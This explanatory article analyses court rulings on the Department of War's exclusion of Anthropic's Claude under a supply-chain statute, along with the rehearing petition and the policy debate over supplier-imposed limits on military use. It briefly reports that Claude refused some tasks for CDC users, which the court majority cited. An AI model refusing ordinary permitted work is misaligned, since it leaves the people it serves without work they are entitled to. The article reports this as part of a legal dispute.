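**Separation of powers.** Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. It relied on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, but Judge Lin thought its short references to procurement statutes did not show that the president had clearly exceeded any constitutional authority. A claim that a president violated a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. She could still forbid agencies to carry out the order, because it was retaliation.

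### What the D.C. Circuit decided

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. On this reasoning, the company's motive is irrelevant. RedState quotes Katsas as calling the manipulation a "certainty", though one with "noble intentions".

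The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. It thought the rulings on the two statutes were compatible, because one statute's terms, "adversary" and "subvert", imply hostility, while the other's, "any person" and "manipulate", do not. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and would resolve statutory ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

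The majority concluded that the department could reasonably doubt Claude because its restrictions had stopped it from performing some tasks for government users, and because there had been a dispute over its use in the overseas operation. Lin's account makes both points look weaker. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the majority did not need proof that Claude would fail in battle, since an officer planning a raid could reasonably worry about a supplier whose staff had questioned an earlier raid.

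The majority also accepted that no milder measure was reasonably available. It said Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review. It doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic's reputation much, because the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority held that the government needed to act quickly and had given the company a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. The six-month phase-out makes that urgency harder to accept, though replacing software throughout a military takes time even when the need is urgent. On the speech claim, the majority found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused an essential contract term. The department had tolerated years of advocacy by the company and kept trying to do business with it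 after Amodei wrote about the limits he wanted.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same continuing negotiations, and the difference between the statutes does not explain why. Part of the reason may be that Lin was also judging the social media posts and the attempted boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

Judge Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it ends a list about sabotage and malicious functions. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

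Her reading fits the rest of the definition better. If any deliberate control over a product counted as manipulation, Congress would have had no reason to specify that an unwanted function must be introduced "maliciously". Katsas makes a good point that Congress changed "adversary" to "any person", but it could have done so to cover criminals or disloyal employees while still requiring a bad motive.

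The majority's reading also reaches far beyond Anthropic. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so each could meet this part of the definition even if it had accepted all lawful uses. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The government would still have to find that excluding such a company was necessary for national security, but deferential judges are unlikely to overturn that finding often.

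### What remains in force

| Use of Claude | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| By the Department of War | The department may exclude it |
| By a contractor, to perform a contract with the department | The department may ban it through the terms of the contract |
| By the same contractor, for unrelated customers | Hegseth's ban is unlawful |
| By a civilian agency | The agency may use it, or choose another supplier for a lawful reason |

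The second row causes the most trouble in practice. The standard contract clause forbids excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether that includes a contractor's payroll software if it runs on Claude. Steptoe noted on October 19 that the department had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government "only had to win once" to create this risk.

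On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also says the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, which presumably include *Hesai*. The government responded on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

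Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still thinks a rehearing is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when the article appeared on November 20.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August decision granted permanent relief, so the government would have to get it overturned as well. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her finding of retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the dispute.

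Congress could resolve the statutory question by amending § 4713 to require hostile or deceptive intent, or to state that such intent is not needed. It had done neither by early December. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on AI suppliers to the Pentagon, but that bill concerns incident reporting.

### A useful check or an unelected veto

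The government argues that elected leaders and the officers who answer to them should decide how the military fights. At the May hearing, its lawyers said the military could not rely on a company that might withdraw its product over "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supports the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But Thayer thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

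Ambiguous limits make this concern more serious. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator, and its software must either continue or abort an attack that a human approved ten minutes earlier. The officer and the supplier might disagree about whether continuing would be autonomous warfare, and the officer cannot wait for lawyers to settle it. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If so, the department had reason to object, even though the proposal would have loosened the limits.

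A supplier may also refuse for poor reasons, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Anthropic's concerns about reliability are plausible, but another company might withhold its model because its owner has investments in the enemy's economy.

Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, have backed Anthropic. The free speech group FIRE did so in San Francisco with its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed jointly with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute. These groups can back Anthropic without believing that companies should govern the military. A government that can ruin a supplier for criticising it will hear less criticism, including from engineers who know where a system fails. An "all lawful uses" standard also protects people only as well as the law does, and current law may leave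 much AI profiling unrestricted.

Industry groups worry more about unpredictability. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for increasing contractors' uncertainty. Conservatives are divided too. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert sides with Lin against officials who make weak security claims and attack companies on social media.

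"Veto" poorly describes a limit that a supplier states before the sale when the buyer has other suppliers to choose from. Hegseth said the department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. The word fits better once a military has built its systems around one supplier's technology, as Ukraine's forces had with Starlink. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, and the six-month phase-out suggests that the department could not replace Claude immediately.

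Competition also weakens a supplier's check on the government, because officials can turn to another developer or an open-weight model. On a classified network, Anthropic might not learn that someone had broken its terms. Its refusal did make the department's position public, which gave Congress and the courts something to examine. But a dispute between a company and a cabinet secretary cannot replace a statute that says when the government may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without a human decision.

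The government has a legitimate reason to exclude a supplier whose terms it cannot accept, including from its contractors' products. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the department inherits limits it never agreed to. But that reason does not justify calling the supplier an adversary or cutting it off from unrelated customers. The department could protect itself by settling ambiguous terms before it signs, requiring suppliers to keep a deployed model running during a dispute, and testing a replacement in advance.
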